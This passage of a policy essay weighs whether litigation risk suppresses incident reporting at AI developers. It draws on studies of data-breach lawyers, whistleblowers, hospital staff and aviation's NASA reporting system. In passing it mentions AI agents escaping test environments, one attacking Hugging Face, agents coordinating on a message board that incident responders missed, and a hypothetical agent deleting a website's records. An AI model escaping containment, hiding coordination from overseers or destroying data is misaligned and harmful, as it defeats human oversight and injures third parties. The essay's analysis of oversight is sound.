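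A comparison with Britain supports the idea that lawsuits cause the silence. Woods told the technology site The Stack that the extreme approach is much less common there, where litigation over breaches matters less. This is the impression of one researcher, though he knows the field well.

The study covers warnings that staff write before an incident in less detail. Most interviewees thought that companies kept running security tests and risk assessments even though privilege rarely covers them. Some lawyers, however, toned down alarming assessments or kept them from becoming final. At an AI company, an engineer's report of an open network port is this kind of early warning, whereas a consultant's reconstruction of an agent's escape is the post-incident work that lawyers restrict. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about AI developers' post-incident reports than about their engineers'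 warnings.

AI developers also differ from the companies in the study, most of which were victims. A developer whose own agent attacks someone has more to fear from a candid report. But OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face about three weeks after fifteen attorneys general wrote to it, and it let in outside investigators. With regulators and customers demanding an explanation, it may have judged that silence would do it more harm, though outsiders can't tell what its staff decided not to write down.

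### What stops employees

Employees may stay silent for different reasons than their company's lawyers do. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker looked for what motivated each person and what held them back, and gave their results as ranges because the evidence was often unclear.

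| What held the whistleblower back | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Social pressure | 47–77% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 17–60% |
| Worry about the effect on the organisation | 7–17% |

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, so the fear of it was realistic. The rarest factor was worry about the effect on the organisation, which is the closest of these factors to a fear that a report will be used against the company. This is weak evidence, though, because all 30 people did report, and their reports succeeded. Neither list would include an employee who kept quiet to spare the company a lawsuit.

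Beri and Baker concede that their sample of famous cases probably overrepresents people who gave their names. It is more useful for showing where people go when an internal report fails. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. A company that discourages written reports may therefore lose control of the reports and still not prevent disclosure.

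Research on hospitals includes people who did not report incidents. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans et al., 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. Both groups cited lack of feedback more often than any other barrier (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses).

The US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008. In 62% of all cases, staff had not thought the event was something to report. Fear of lawsuits may have affected some of these judgments, but most of the missing reports had more ordinary causes.

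Gallagher and colleagues (2006) tested the effect of lawsuits more directly by surveying about 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada, where the malpractice systems differ. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors. Their support for disclosure was not associated with how likely they thought a lawsuit was. But doctors may not act on the attitudes they report in a survey when they make a real mistake, and telling a patient is different from filing an internal report.

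The findings about feedback and unclear rules probably apply to AI developers. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not hear about the agents' message board in time, but there is no public evidence that staff kept quiet because they feared a subpoena.

But lawsuits over AI are more recent than most of this research, and AI staff are getting advice that could make them cautious. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends that staff consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. It also relays a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department. If staff heed that warning, a company that sends reports through its lawyers to keep them out of court may also discourage people from reporting.

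### What pilots get in return

Aviation has tried to make reporting less risky. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a database that anyone can search. The FAA generally may not use the reports to punish pilots.

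A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way, though the FAA can still record the violation. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved an accident or a crime, and must not have shown that the pilot was unfit to fly. The pilot must also have had no recorded violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show how much the immunity contributed, because there is no comparable group of pilots without it. Denmark allows a before-and-after comparison because in 2001 it introduced confidential reporting for aviation staff, with protection from punishment for most mistakes. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), the country's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first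 year, up from 15 the year before.

Protection can't fully explain that increase, because the same Danish law made it an offence not to report. Still, the increase suggests that a legal duty to report need not discourage people from reporting if the law also limits the consequences for those who do.

AI developers could copy parts of the aviation system. An outside body could collect accounts of near misses from several companies, remove the names and warn the others, which nobody did for TWA. The immunity is harder to copy because it appeals to pilots who want to keep their licences. AI engineers don't have licences, and they usually fear their employer more than a regulator. The American immunity also does not cover accidents, so a similar rule for AI might cover an incident in which an agent opened a stranger's web page, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

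### A company that nobody outside can question

Secrecy can also make a reporting channel worse. If no outsider can compel a company to produce its reports, managers can ignore them at little risk, and employees notice. At least 40% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers held back because they doubted that anyone would act, and the hospital staff complained most about lack of feedback. If the threat of a subpoena makes managers take reports more seriously, it may encourage staff to write more of them.

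In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's monitoring worked and its staff discussed the danger, but no outsider could challenge the decision at the time. The public learned of the discussion only after eight people had died, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The decision may have been reasonable in June 2025, but outsiders can assess that only if they see what the reviewers knew and recommended.

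A cautious company could respond to the lawsuits by reporting users to the police more often. It could also read fewer conversations, or tell reviewers to stop writing recommendations, as data-breach lawyers told forensic investigators to do. Each response would reduce the chance of another document showing that managers had overruled a warning. Only reporting more users could prevent a shooting, but it would also send the police to some people who were never going to hurt anyone.

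Disclosure may increase or reduce reporting, depending on who writes the report and what happens to it. Managers also have little reason to assume that frequent internal reporting is a liability, given the earlier finding that companies with more internal reports faced fewer material lawsuits.

### The engineer under three designs

Suppose the engineer's company leaves its tests running after her report on Monday. On Thursday another agent gets out through the same gap and deletes the website's customer records, and the website's operator sues.

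Full legal exposure is close to the present position in California, apart from privilege. The operator can demand the engineer's write-up and use it to show that the company had known about the gap for three days. A manager who foresees this on Monday has a strong reason to stop the tests, and a reason to ask the engineer to phone next time instead of writing.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting reports about cyberattacks from disclosure, but not the underlying facts. The protection would cover a company's response to an incident, including messages among its technical staff, but not security work done before the incident. The company could share the protected material with regulators or insurers without losing protection. In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts, and in the most ambitious version, software or independent providers would preserve server logs and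 other evidence for plaintiffs.

The engineer's write-up fits this design poorly because it is both a response to the weekend's escape and a warning before Thursday's. If the shield covers it, the operator can learn from the logs that two agents got out, but not that anyone warned the company after the first escape. He could question the engineer under oath about what she saw, but whether he could ask what she told her manager would depend on how the legislature drafted the shield. A good draft would treat the date of a warning and the name of the manager who received it as facts, and protect only her opinions and recommendations.

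She would also need an exception that let her use the report herself if the company punished her for making it. That is already a concern at OpenAI. AIWI points out that the company's policy doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of staff reports, which could weaken a retaliation case.

Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy, under which it can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it and meets other conditions. If the engineer's company had told the state and the operator about the gap on Tuesday, it could have earned a reduction, and the operator might have had time to protect his records. If the company lost the reduction when the engineer told the state first, it would have another reason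 to act on her report.

A discount on penalties would be worth little in California. SB 53's penalties are small for a large developer, and deleting a website's records would probably not trigger them. The operator's lawsuit is a greater risk to the company, and the state can't reduce the damages without taking money from the person who was harmed.

| Design | The engineer would want | The company would want | The website's operator would want |
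|---|---|---|---|
| Full exposure | Her name out of public filings, and the report as proof that she warned | Fewer written opinions, and lawyers in the discussion | Every document, above all Monday's |
| Shield for reports | Freedom to use her own report against the company | A shield that also hides when managers learned of the gap | The logs, and the date of the warning |
| Reduced penalties | Protection for her own mistakes as well as the company's | A clear deadline and a large discount | Early notice and full compensation |

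The cyber study supports a narrow shield at most. Its clearest evidence of lost knowledge concerns the analysis and recommendations that outside investigators would have written after an incident, so the case for protecting those is strongest. It gives much less reason to shield warnings that employees write beforehand, which are also the best evidence that a company ignored a danger. Either rule could include lower penalties for companies that give prompt notice, if the penalties were high enough for the reduction to matter. The hardest part of applying the shield would be deciding when an incident starts at a company whose AI agents often misbehave.

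### Figures that developers could publish

None of the studies measured reporting inside an AI developer. The public evidence from these companies is mostly anecdotal, and some of it is ambiguous. Ilya Sutskever, for example, feared that his 52-page memo about Altman would leak, but he still wrote it.

OpenAI could supply much better evidence. If Alabama's subpoena for the names of staff who had raised concerns frightened people, the number of written concerns might have fallen after August 2026, or the share of anonymous ones might have risen, but outsiders can't check this unless OpenAI publishes the figures.

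The monthly totals would need careful reading because OpenAI was finding more incidents that autumn, which should have increased reports, while its dismissal of three safety researchers might have reduced them. Figures from a developer that had received no such subpoena would help separate these effects. It would also help to know how often staff added a lawyer to an incident discussion and how many post-incident reviews ended without a written report.

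Even these figures would miss people who noticed a problem and told nobody. To learn about them, a developer would have to let an outside organisation survey its staff anonymously about what they had seen, whether they had reported it and, if not, why.
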